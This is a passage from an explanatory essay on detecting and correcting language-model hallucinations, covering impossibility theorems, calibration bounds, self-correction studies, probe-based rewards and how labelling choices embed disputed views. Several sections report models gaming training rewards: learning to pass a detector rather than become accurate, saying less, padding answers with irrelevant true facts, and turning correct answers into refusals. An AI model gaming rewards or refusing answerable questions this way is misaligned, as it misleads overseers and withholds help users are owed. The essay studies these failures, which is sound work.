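Now let the candidates be the set of all numbers and, for each $n$, the set $\{1,\dots,n\}$, and let the model produce all numbers. The set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because every finite subset of it lies inside some $\{1,\dots,n\}$. By the two theorems, no detector can work for this list. We can also prove this directly by showing how the opponent wins.

The opponent presents 1 repeatedly until the detector's verdict is "hallucinates". This must happen eventually, because otherwise the examples would be a complete presentation of $\{1\}$, the model would be hallucinating, and the detector would be wrong forever. The opponent then presents 2 repeatedly until the verdict is again "hallucinates", which must happen for the same reason, now with $K=\{1,2\}$. The opponent continues with 3, 4 and so on.

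If the detector ever stops outputting "hallucinates", the opponent stays at its current number and the detector is wrong from then on. Otherwise, the opponent eventually presents every number, so $K$ is the set of all numbers and the model never hallucinates. The detector fails in this case too, because it outputs "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

Detection is difficult because a number the detector hasn't seen may be false or may just appear later. The proof holds even if the detector has unlimited computing power.

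Producing true statements can be easier than checking someone else's. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for any numbered list of infinite sets, a program can learn from true examples to produce new true statements with only finitely many errors. A modified list shows how this is compatible with the impossibility of detection. Every candidate on it contains all the even numbers. One candidate also contains every odd number, and each of the others contains only the first $n$ odd numbers for some $n$. The opponent can defeat any detector as before, by holding back the next odd number and presenting new even ones in the meantime. A generator that produces only even numbers never makes a mistake, but it leaves out everything doubtful, which could be half of what is true.

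### What labelled errors add

In the second theorem, the opponent has to present every statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection is then possible for every list. After each example, the detector checks whether the model can produce any of the statements labelled false so far. It answers "hallucinates" if the model can, and "does not hallucinate" otherwise. A faultless model always passes this check. If a model can produce a false statement, the detector catches the model once that statement is presented with its label.

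This detector ignores the statements labelled true and doesn't need the list of candidates. It only looks up labelled errors, so it can't flag a false statement until somebody has labelled it. The next label can therefore change a verdict of "does not hallucinate", but not a verdict of "hallucinates". The theorem also assumes a standard of truth without giving a way to find one. The proof uses the correctness of the labels only to equate "labelled false" with "false", so if a developer had labelled every statement according to a mistaken theory, the detector would settle on whether the model agrees with that theory.

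A learner can get more from labels when it also uses the list. Gold proved that a learner can identify $K$ from labelled examples for every numbered list. The learner guesses the first candidate that fits all the labels so far, and every wrong candidate before $K$ eventually conflicts with some label. In the example with $\{1,\dots,n\}$, the label "7 is false" leaves six candidates, from $\{1\}$ to $\{1,\dots,6\}$. All six exclude every number above 7, so the learner can flag 8 or 1,000 without a label for either. That inference depends on the list of possible worlds, which the developer has to supply.

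Karbasi and colleagues argue that the contrast between their theorems supports training on human feedback. The second theorem shows that labelling everything is enough for detection, but it doesn't show that the labels must come from people. The paper also leaves open whether a practical number of labels would be enough.

Whether detection needs labelled errors depends on which sets of statements are candidates for the set of true statements. Suppose that, for every statement, each candidate contains either the statement or its negation, but not both. Then no candidate can lie strictly inside another. If one did, the larger would contain a statement that the smaller lacks. The smaller would contain that statement's negation, so the larger would contain both, contradicting the assumption. Angluin's condition therefore holds, and true examples are enough for detection, because a true statement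 such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" also labels "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as an error.

The impossibility result therefore applies to text that doesn't reveal what is false. Real text partly reveals it. Text rarely lists the dates on which Ann was not born, but her true birthday rules out the other 364 for a detector that knows people have only one. The detector still has to know that the stated birthday is true, and in both theorems it receives examples that someone has already vouched for.

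### When some of the examples are wrong

A single false statement among the examples can make learning impossible. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a list of candidates, each containing every statement except one. If all the examples are true, the learner can guess that the false statement is the first in the numbering that it hasn't seen, and will eventually be right. If one example may be false, an opponent choosing the examples can present every statement in order, which fits every candidate because the one statement it excludes could be the false example.

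Detection fails when the examples don't show which statement is false. Suppose a model produces every statement except statement 1. If statement 1 is the only false statement, the model makes no errors, but if statement 2 is the only false one, the model hallucinates. The detector receives the same examples in both cases.

Karbasi and colleagues also leave open what happens when labels are wrong. A short argument shows that if at most $k$ labels are wrong, detection is possible exactly when every two candidates differ on at least $2k+1$ statements. In that case, the detector can guess the first candidate that conflicts with at most $k$ labels. The true candidate always meets this test, and any other eventually conflicts with at least $k+1$ labels. If two candidates differ on $2k$ statements or fewer, the opponent can choose labels that are within $k$ mistakes of both.

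Two possible worlds might differ only in whether Ann was born on 3 March or 4 March. If a labeller marks both dates as true, one label is wrong in either world, and no detector can determine which. A realistic list of worlds would contain many pairs this similar, so even one wrong label would remove the guarantee.

Real label errors are less harmful than this suggests, because no opponent places them where they do the most damage, and several people can label the same statement. But Chen and colleagues found that noisy training labels hurt fine-tuned detectors most.

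Li and colleagues mainly study a weaker signal, pairs of statements in which one is true and the other false, but the learner isn't told which. A candidate set of true statements and its exact opposite fit the same pairs, so no learner can separate them. Learners can also fail to separate candidates that aren't exact opposites. If neither candidate contains the other, clean pairs can separate them only if at least one statement is true in both and none is false in both.

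Any two serious accounts of the world agree that many things are false, so they don't meet this condition. Suppose Australia's capital is Canberra in one account and Sydney in another, and both accounts place Paris in France, not Spain. The opponent can pair the two claims about Australia, and pair the two claims about Paris. Both accounts fit these pairs, and more pairs of this kind would not help tell the accounts apart.

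Contrast-consistent search trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation. These pairs provide even less information about which statements are true, because every consistent account of the world fits all of them.

Pairs have an advantage over single examples in some cases. When exactly one statement is false, every correct pair contains it. A learner can find it by counting how many pairs leave out each statement, even if some finite number of pairs are wrong. A learner that sees single examples can't tolerate even one wrong example on the same list.

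### How much the impossibility matters

The first theorem requires a detector to eventually stop making mistakes altogether, but a user would accept a low error rate. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study this weaker requirement for programs that generate statements. They let a generator make infinitely many errors, as long as the long-run share of steps with an error is at most $\beta$.

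Some collections of infinite sets can't be handled by any generator that makes only finitely many errors, but can be handled by one whose errors continue forever at a long-run rate of zero. Each higher permitted error rate makes it possible to handle further collections, although some can't be handled at any rate below 100%. All these collections are uncountable, because generators can already handle every countable collection of infinite sets with only finitely many errors.

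Tolerating errors doesn't help detectors with the list of sets $\{1,\dots,n\}$. Suppose a detector is guaranteed to be wrong at most 10% of the time in the long run. The opponent waits at each number until at least 80% of all the verdicts so far have been "hallucinates", which must happen if the guarantee holds. If the opponent goes on to present every number, all those "hallucinates" verdicts were wrong, and the detector's error rate keeps returning to 80% or more. The same argument rules out any guaranteed error rate below 50%, and a detector can achieve 50% by alternating its verdicts.

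Karbasi and colleagues suggest another relaxation, in which the detector only has to determine whether the share of false statements exceeds a threshold. This may help on other lists but not on this one, because nearly everything the model produces is false if $K$ is $\{1,\dots,n\}$, and nothing is false if $K$ is all the numbers.

Another objection is that nobody chooses real training text to mislead a detector. Karbasi and colleagues reply that their results carry over to examples drawn at random. But the theorem requires the detector to succeed for every candidate, however far-fetched. A detector that started with a probability for each candidate could ignore the unlikely ones and might do well on average. Its developer would have to decide how likely each candidate is, which is another way of supplying a standard.

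The most serious objection is that the theorem is about verdicts on whole models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a model has some chance of hallucinating if it gives every string a positive probability, as language models commonly do. If $G$ includes everything such a model could produce, the right verdict is always "hallucinates" and a detector is unnecessary. $G$ therefore has to be narrower, for example the statements whose probability exceeds some cutoff, and the cutoff then affects which models pass.

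Judging single statements in the limit is easy by comparison. A detector can flag every statement until it appears among the true examples. Every true statement eventually appears and loses its flag, while false statements stay flagged, so the verdict on each statement is eventually right, for every list and without any labelled errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because there may never be a time when the verdicts on all of a model's statements are right at once.

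But this detector is hardly useful, because it flags every true statement it hasn't yet read, like a reference checker that treats anything its source doesn't mention as false. So asking about statements instead of models changes the answer from "impossible" to "trivial", but we can't tell from either answer how often a detector will be right about a chatbot's next statement.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detection as hypothesis testing, which measures how surprising an observation would be if some assumption were true. A simple test of this kind needs no labelled errors. Suppose a detector has scored 99 answers that people have checked and found correct. The operator flags a new answer if at most four of the 99 scored at least as high. If the new answer is correct and comes from the same source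 as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, assuming no ties. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and being flagged.

This limits false positives however good or bad the detector is, but guarantees nothing about false negatives. A detector that gave hallucinations the same distribution of scores as correct answers would catch only 5% of them, and the operator would need labelled errors to discover this. The limit also depends on whoever checked the 99 correct answers having judged them correctly.

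### What a model's own probabilities reveal

Kalai and colleagues also use probabilities in the lower bound on hallucination mentioned at the start, which relates how often a model produces errors to how well its probabilities separate valid statements from invalid ones. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, $\mathcal V$, and errors, $\mathcal E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ and contains no errors. The trained model has its own distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that it produces a statement in $\mathcal E$.

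Any such model can also act as a sorter, by classifying a statement $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal E|$ and as an error otherwise. To test the sorter, draw half the statements from $p$ and half at random from $\mathcal E$, with every error equally likely. The share it gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where the letters stand for "is it valid". The theorem states that

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

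The last term, $\delta$, is the absolute difference between the total probabilities that $p$ and $\hat p$ give to the statements classified as valid. It measures how badly calibrated the model is. Ordinary pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the totals differ, the model can fit the text better by scaling its probabilities for those statements up or down.

Suppose people write equally often about the birthdays of ten people, and the model's training sample includes only eight of them. Of the 3,650 possible statements, 10 are valid and 3,640 are errors. The model gives each of the eight birthdays in its sample a probability of 0.1. For each of the other two people, it spreads 0.1 evenly over 365 dates, which gives each date 1/3,650, just below the threshold of 1/3,640.

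The sorter therefore accepts the eight known birthdays and rejects everything else. It wrongly rejects two of the ten valid statements and accepts no errors. Valid statements make up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}=\tfrac12\times\tfrac{2}{10}=0.1$. Both $p$ and $\hat p$ give the accepted statements a total of 0.8, so $\delta=0$. The bound is

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 0.2-\frac{10}{3640}-0=0.197.$$

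The model's actual error rate is $0.2\times\tfrac{364}{365}=0.199$, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

The example also shows why the theorem holds. The two unknown birthdays have a total probability of 0.2 in the text, and a calibrated model must also put 0.2 on statements below the threshold. But it can give each of the two true dates at most 1/3,640, so almost all of the 0.2 goes to wrong dates.

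A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" for the two people. Its sorter would accept this reply, although the reply has zero probability in the example's text. The accepted statements would then have a total probability of 1 under $\hat p$ and 0.8 under $p$, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect models to be poorly calibrated in this sense if later training has taught them not to hallucinate.

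Sorting errors can come from a model's limitations as well as from missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it can't distinguish the valid continuation from the invalid one. If the prompts are equally common and these are the only two continuations, it will be wrong half the time, however much text it is trained on.

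The theorem is encouraging for detection because it implies that, if its other terms are negligible, a calibrated model that produces errors 2% of the time can classify statements as true or false with at most 1% misclassified. However, the false statements in that test are random, and so often easier to reject than the plausible mistakes that models make.

The bound also doesn't limit a separate detector that has other evidence, such as a database of birthdays. In the example, even the model's own probabilities make a good detector. Every wrong birthday falls below the threshold, because the model spreads its guesses over many dates. A myth repeated often in the training text would get a high probability, so this detector would miss it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the training text contains no errors. It also takes the division into $\mathcal V$ and $\mathcal E$ as given.

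Under the same assumption, a developer can estimate a model's minimum hallucination rate without labelling any errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Counting these birthdays requires no answer key, but it doesn't identify which of the model's answers are wrong.

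## Correcting a model with a detector's verdicts

A developer can use a detector's flags to have a model rewrite the flagged answer, which leaves the model itself unchanged, or to train the model to make fewer such errors. A wrong flag can spoil one answer during rewriting, but if the detector keeps making the same mistake, training on its flags can change how the model answers everyone.

### Asking a model to check itself

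The simplest correction method uses no detector and asks the model to review its own answer. Early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their answers and then try again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, and GPT-3.5's had fallen from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

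Earlier papers had reported gains, but their experiments used the answer key to stop the model once it was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing could explain most of this gain. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, two different guesses among the other four will include the right one half the time. That alone would raise accuracy to 87.9%.

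Newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic problems that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying a list of conditions. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers, its accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, its accuracy rose only from 11% to 13.5%, and it changed 77% of the answers it had originally got right. It was probably guessing most of the time in both rounds.

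Whether revision helps also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,h,$$

where $a$ is the initial accuracy, $r$ is the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and $h$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% and spoiled 19%, and its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. A model with the same two rates that started at 80% would lose 8 points. Llama-3.1-8B usually scores above 80% on this test, so the second pass may partly have repaired answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Revision lowered the accuracy of 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on yes-no questions about a passage, but of only 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

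Unlike a logic problem, a question about someone's birthday contains nothing that helps the model check its answer. Finding an error seems harder than repairing it. When *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) gave models their own flagged errors, all but Llama-3.2-3B used the feedback. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction helped with and without outside sources, but more consistently with them.

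### Correcting one answer with an outside checker

An outside checker can find errors that the model would miss, but its false alarms can lead the model to change correct claims. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured both effects in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared the claims with European treatment guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected ones, up to three times. Testing four ways of searching the guidelines, with three runs of each, produced 1,920 final answers.

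The researchers then checked all 606 first-round rejections by hand. Only 284, or 47%, were real errors. Another 235 of the rejected claims agreed with the guidelines, and the rest followed a different source or edition. The 606 rejections came from 160 distinct claims. Of these, 59 were false, and 38 of those ended up properly corrected. The checker had misjudged another 75, and GPT-5.4 introduced errors into 15 of them. A stronger checker might have prevented some of this damage, but given the same evidence, GPT-5.4 also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that agreed with the guidelines.

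Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers still contained a genuine error. They counted 49 such errors, 17 of which the corrections had introduced, but they counted only errors in claims that the checker still rejected. A physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five that were wrong. From this, the researchers estimate about 450 errors among 14,274 accepted claims, with a plausible range from 95 (almost twice the number they counted) to 963.

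### Features as Rewards

Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than correcting single answers does, because every response the model writes during training needs a reward. Checking each one with a web search would be slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probes instead of searches to train Google's Gemma-3-12B.

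The probes first needed labels. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long, detailed answers, from which Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about 5 million claims. Gemini checked each claim twice using web search. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% not supported. The other 12% were claims that it couldn't settle or on which its two verdicts differed. Gemini also graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw unsupported claims. The finished system has four stages:

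1. One probe finds the stretches of text that make checkable claims.
2. A second probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false, and flags those that score at least 0.7.
3. Gemma decides whether to keep the flagged claim, correct it or retract it. A retraction tells the reader that Gemma can't vouch for the claim.
4. During training, a third probe grades corrections and a fourth grades retractions. The grade becomes the reward.

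The reward for a correction is the probe's estimate of the chance that it fixes the error, limited to the range 0.1 to 0.95. Retractions are easier to get right, so their rewards are capped at about 0.62. A copy of Gemma also checks that the reply is readable and specific, and replies that fail this check get a reward of zero or less. The published rules give no positive reward for keeping a claim.

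A model trained on a detector's verdicts may learn to pass the detector without becoming more accurate. As a precaution, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processed the trained model's text, so training could change the text but not the network the probes were reading. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations after training.

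### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new prompts and report a 58% fall in hallucinations. This figure includes corrections that the system inserts while Gemma is writing. For each correction, Gemma writes 32 candidates, and the program selects the action that appears in most of them and then the candidate with the highest probe score. The table breaks down the total, using averages of the published results from three training runs.

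| System | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | A further 35% |
| The same, after subtracting errors resolved and adding true claims spoiled | 7.4 | A further 12.5% |

Only the first 10% comes from a change in the model's own behaviour, which would remain if someone used the trained Gemma without the probes. The 35% comes from the effect of corrections on the text that follows them. A correction can stop Gemma from building on an early mistake, and it may also make the model more cautious. Goodfire reports a 24.9% reduction from this effect even with the untrained Gemma, whose corrections resolved only about a fifth of the errors that the probes caught. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from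 interrupting the model, whether or not the correction resolves the error. When corrections were not inserted into the text and only one candidate was generated for each, the trained system's total reduction was 31%.

The last 12.5% is a net figure. Per answer, the probes caught 5.4 errors, and Gemma resolved 3.1 of them, more often by retracting the claim than by supplying the right fact. The probes also wrongly flagged 0.9 true claims per answer, and Gemma changed practically all of them. Before training, it had kept 29% to 44% of such claims. One would expect this drop, because training did not reward keeping a claim.

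One of the published examples appears to come from an explanation of contract law that used an imaginary sculptor called Moreau. Gemma interrupted the explanation with a statement that no such sculptor was known. Such interruptions derailed about 3% of answers. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, Gemma began to describe it and then repeatedly wrote that it did not know the case.

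Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches would have cost $344,000, about 90 times as much, but their comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked the 5 million claims in batches of ten. At the same price of $35 per thousand requests, checking every claim twice and grading the 660,000 replies would cost about $58,000. With the labels included, the searches would have cost between five and six times as much as using the probes. The saving would grow if the developer used the same probes for more training runs.

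The training method and the grader both matter. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples graded by Gemini reduced hallucinations by 39% with inserted corrections, in a single run. In an earlier version of the project, Gemma graded its own replies in words, without probes, and training on those grades made it hallucinate more.

### The same judge marked the test

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training labels and also marked the test answers, using the same prompts and search tools. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are therefore "internally consistent by construction". Strictly, the 58% figure measures the fall in the number of claims that Gemini rejects.

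Random mistakes by Gemini would mostly add noise to the comparison, but systematic ones could inflate the result. Suppose Gemini always rejects a certain kind of true claim, and the original Gemma makes two such claims per answer. If training only removed those two claims, measured hallucinations would fall by 11%, slightly more than the 10% that the researchers attribute to the model's changed behaviour.

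The team tried to guard against this by checking more than 500 random examples of Gemini's work by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Scores on standard tests with fixed answer keys changed little, although accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. These tests suggest that training did little general damage, but they don't measure errors in long answers. It would be much better evidence if people or an unrelated judge marked the same 999 test answers.

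### Rewards for saying less, or something else

Other developers reward factual accuracy directly. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward based on VeriScore, a reference checker that uses Google Search. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the search supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{preferred}].$$

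The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third, meant to keep answers relevant, adds $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The researchers trained versions with different terms switched on, then had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Share of comparisons won |
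|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision won the fewest comparisons, because it padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

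Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that models can raise their precision by saying less. When they fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers in a preliminary stage, precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. This didn't happen when they used precision as the reward, perhaps because they added 1 to the number of claims in the denominator. An answer with one claim, if it is true, gets a reward of 0.5, while an answer with nine claims, all true, gets 0.9.

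On short questions, a model can say less by refusing to answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) found that one method of checking a model's knowledge achieved high precision partly by turning many correct answers into refusals. Developers try to prevent such shortcuts by also rewarding other qualities. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards correct final answers as well as factual reasoning steps, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

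*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward to discourage a model from adding claims that the supplied documents don't support. In one example, a model correctly says that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889, then adds that it took 2.5 million rivets. The rivet count is true, but it is treated as an error because the document doesn't mention it. The reward subtracts a risk score that a small classifier calculates from the model's internal states. On RAGTruth, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 3 to 11 percentage points lower than with the strongest rival system.

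But that classifier learned from pairs of true and false answers in TruthfulQA, whose labels mark whether an answer is factually correct, not whether a document supports it. Bang and colleagues also found that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are doubtful. A developer who reuses such a classifier also relies on the labels it was trained on, even if the new task defines hallucination differently.

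Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made their training and test checks more independent than the Goodfire team did. Llama-3.3-70B checked claims during training, and VeriScore's own models checked them during testing. Both used the same procedure and Google Search, though, so a falsehood that dominates search results could pass both checks. No person checked the answers; the researchers say that would have cost about $4 per answer.

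A probe can also fail badly as a reward even when it is an excellent detector. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe to recognise correct solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, with an AUROC of 0.98. Accuracy rose by 12 points when they used the probe to pick the best of 16 solutions, but fell by 22 points in one experiment and 25 in another when they used it as the reward in further training. Accuracy didn't collapse when a solution also had to pass an exact arithmetic check to earn the full reward.

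This was a Stanford course project that used one puzzle and a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the students didn't repeat the reward experiment on a larger model. It shows that a high AUROC doesn't make a probe safe to train on, but not how often such failures would happen in a model like Gemma, which is 24 times larger. Few factual questions have a check as exact as the one that prevented the collapse.

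### The path of one labelling error

One of the randomly chosen examples in *Features as Rewards* shows how a labelling error could get into a model. It concerns the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Gemma wrote that men tended to reject unfairly low offers more often than women. After a probe flagged the claim, Gemma replied that research "does not suggest men reject unfair offers more often than women". Gemini graded the reply as a successful correction.

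That grade looks wrong. Gemini's own note calls the matter complex and says that *some* studies show no significant difference. This suggests that the original claim was too simple, but it doesn't justify a flat denial. The example comes from the test, but the same judge with the same instructions produced the training labels, so a similar mistake there would pass through these steps:

1. **Judge.** Gemini marks the original claim "not supported" and the denial "fixed". It checks the claim twice, which removes some random slips but not a mistake that it makes both times.
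2. **Probe.** One wrong label among millions has almost no effect. But if Gemini regularly treats mixed evidence as a refutation, many labels contain the same error. One probe learns to flag such claims, and another learns to give denials high scores.
3. **Reward.** Gemma writes 32 replies to a flagged claim. Suppose 16 deny it and earn 0.8 each, and the other 16 retract it and earn 0.6 each. The average is 0.7, so the denials are above average and the retractions below it.
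4. **Model.** Training makes denials more likely and retractions less likely. Gemma may then start denying similar claims in ordinary answers, where no probe is running.

When Gemini grades the trained model's answers, it rejects fewer claims, and this counts as a reduction in hallucinations.

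## Disputed facts: how a developer's view enters, and who else could set the standard

In the ultimatum-game example, Gemini rewarded a flat denial although the research was mixed. This could have happened even if nobody at Goodfire had an opinion on the question. A developer with an opinion can pass it into a model in the same way, and on some questions no available label is neutral.

### What people can disagree about

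Four questions about the minimum wage show the range.

| Question | What could change the label |
|---|---|
| Did the US federal minimum wage rise to $7.25 an hour in July 2009? | Only a mistake |
| What is the minimum wage in California? | The date |
| Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment? | Which studies count |
| Is the minimum wage too low? | Which studies count, and what a minimum wage is for |

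Any competent checker who looks up the 2009 rise will reach the same verdict. The California question also has one right answer on any given day, so a developer can date the label and check it again later. Economists have published conflicting results on employment, and the effect may depend on the place and the size of the rise. The best label for a one-line claim may therefore be "undetermined", which isn't an option in a yes-or-no benchmark. Whether the minimum wage is too low depends partly on facts that a detector can check, such as rents, but two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how many lost jobs a pay rise would justify.

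Most of the hallucinations that have caused scandals are much simpler. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) collect several in *Beyond Accuracy*. ChatGPT told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children. It also put an American law professor on a list of sexual harassers and cited a Washington Post report that doesn't exist. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. These statements are false whatever one's political outlook, and so are invented citations. Developers could therefore remove many hallucinations without settling any controversy.

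The share of hallucinations that involve disputed facts is harder to estimate, because benchmark developers tend to delete disputed questions, as Haas and colleagues did with SimpleQA. People also disagree about which questions are disputed. If a developer treats any public disagreement as a dispute, its detector will have to leave well-refuted claims about vaccines unflagged. If the developer counts only disagreement among experts, it has to choose the experts.

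Checking an answer claim by claim cannot detect a bias that Li and colleagues call a "consensus illusion", in which the answer presents one perspective as if everyone shared it. For example, an answer could describe five real studies that found job losses after a wage rise and leave out five that found none. Every claim in it would be true, so its precision would be 100%.

### From a claim to a label

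Suppose a developer collecting labelled claims to train a detector considers including "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment". In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue that such labels are design decisions, although developers often treat them as neutral observations. Their case study is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

The developer first decides which claims to include in the collection. Fifty claims about the harm done by wage laws and five about the benefits could all have correct labels, but a detector trained on them would be exposed to far more of one side's errors. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took prompts from real customers. Munn and colleagues think these customers were probably mainly early adopters, developers and entrepreneurs, because access required signing up and heavier use required a credit card. That is plausible, but they have no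 figures on who the customers were.

The next choice is what counts as evidence. Peer-reviewed articles, government statistics and the top search results could each support a different conclusion about the minimum wage. Sources are sometimes excluded for reasons unrelated to their quality. SimpleQA, for example, lost far more questions to publishers' restrictions than to ambiguity or conflicting sources.

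The developer also writes the annotators' instructions. When studies conflict, the developer could tell them to mark a claim false because it is overconfident, unsupported because the evidence doesn't settle it, or true because most of the accepted studies support it. Valjakka and colleagues' experiments showed how much the definition alone can change the labels. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to consider helpfulness and harmlessness as well as truthfulness, so the answer they preferred wasn't necessarily the one they thought most accurate.

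The choice of annotators matters most when the instructions leave room for judgement. InstructGPT's labels came from 40 English-speaking workers, and OpenAI acknowledged that these workers often disagreed. Munn and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to differences in upbringing, education and culture, but they don't measure how answers varied with background.

A simple calculation shows what could happen if they did vary. Suppose 70% of people in group A accept the claim about employment and 30% of people in group B do. If a share $w$ of the annotators comes from group A, the share who accept the claim is

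$$0.7w+0.3(1-w)=0.3+0.4w.$$

When 60% of annotators come from group A, 54% accept the claim, and when 40% do, 46% accept it. A majority vote among five randomly chosen annotators would mark the claim true 57% of the time with the first mix and 43% with the second. With 1,001 annotators, those chances would be more than 99% and less than 1%. Hiring more people makes the label more stable, but also almost entirely dependent on where the developer recruited them.

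The developer then has to resolve the disagreements. One way is to drop the weakest annotators, as Chen and colleagues did for TRIVIA+. This makes sense when annotators are judging whether a document supports a sentence. But on a disputed question, the annotator who disagrees most often with the others may just hold a minority view. Dropping that person raises measured agreement either way, so a high kappa doesn't show whether the developer removed mistakes or opinions.

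Most developers have a judge model apply the standard to far more answers than people could read. In Valjakka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 flagged many more acceptable answers than Claude Opus 4.7 did under the same prompt. The tests didn't measure political lean, but they show that changing suppliers can change many of the labels even when the instructions stay the same. A judge can also favor answers that are common in its training text. Munn and colleagues cite a study in which a model tended to give common answers such as "America" when the right one was Namibia.

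Munn and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's "truth" is a mixture of several theories. Training on web text favours what many people say (consensus), labellers compare answers with the world as they know it (correspondence), and developers want answers that are useful (pragmatism). To illustrate this, they asked several OpenAI models 100 times to complete "Two plus two equals". The larger versions of GPT-3 were wrong up to a quarter of the time, apparently because George Orwell's *1984* made "two plus two equals five" famous. Training on human feedback removed the error from all but one of the later models.

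This is a weak example of contested truth, because nobody disputes the sum. The prompt could have been asking for arithmetic or a quotation, and ChatGPT correctly answered "Five" when the question mentioned the novel. Some apparent disputes like this one disappear once the question is precise. The dispute over employment would narrow too if the question named a place, a year and the size of the rise, though studies might still conflict.

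### Bias and ordinary error

A detector can be inaccurate without favouring anyone. Suppose one wrongly flags 10% of the true claims made by supporters of party A and 10% of those from supporters of party B. Another might wrongly flag 2% of the true claims from A's supporters and 12% from B's. If the two groups make equal numbers of true claims, the second detector wrongly flags only 7% of them overall, so it is more accurate on these claims but biased against party B's supporters.

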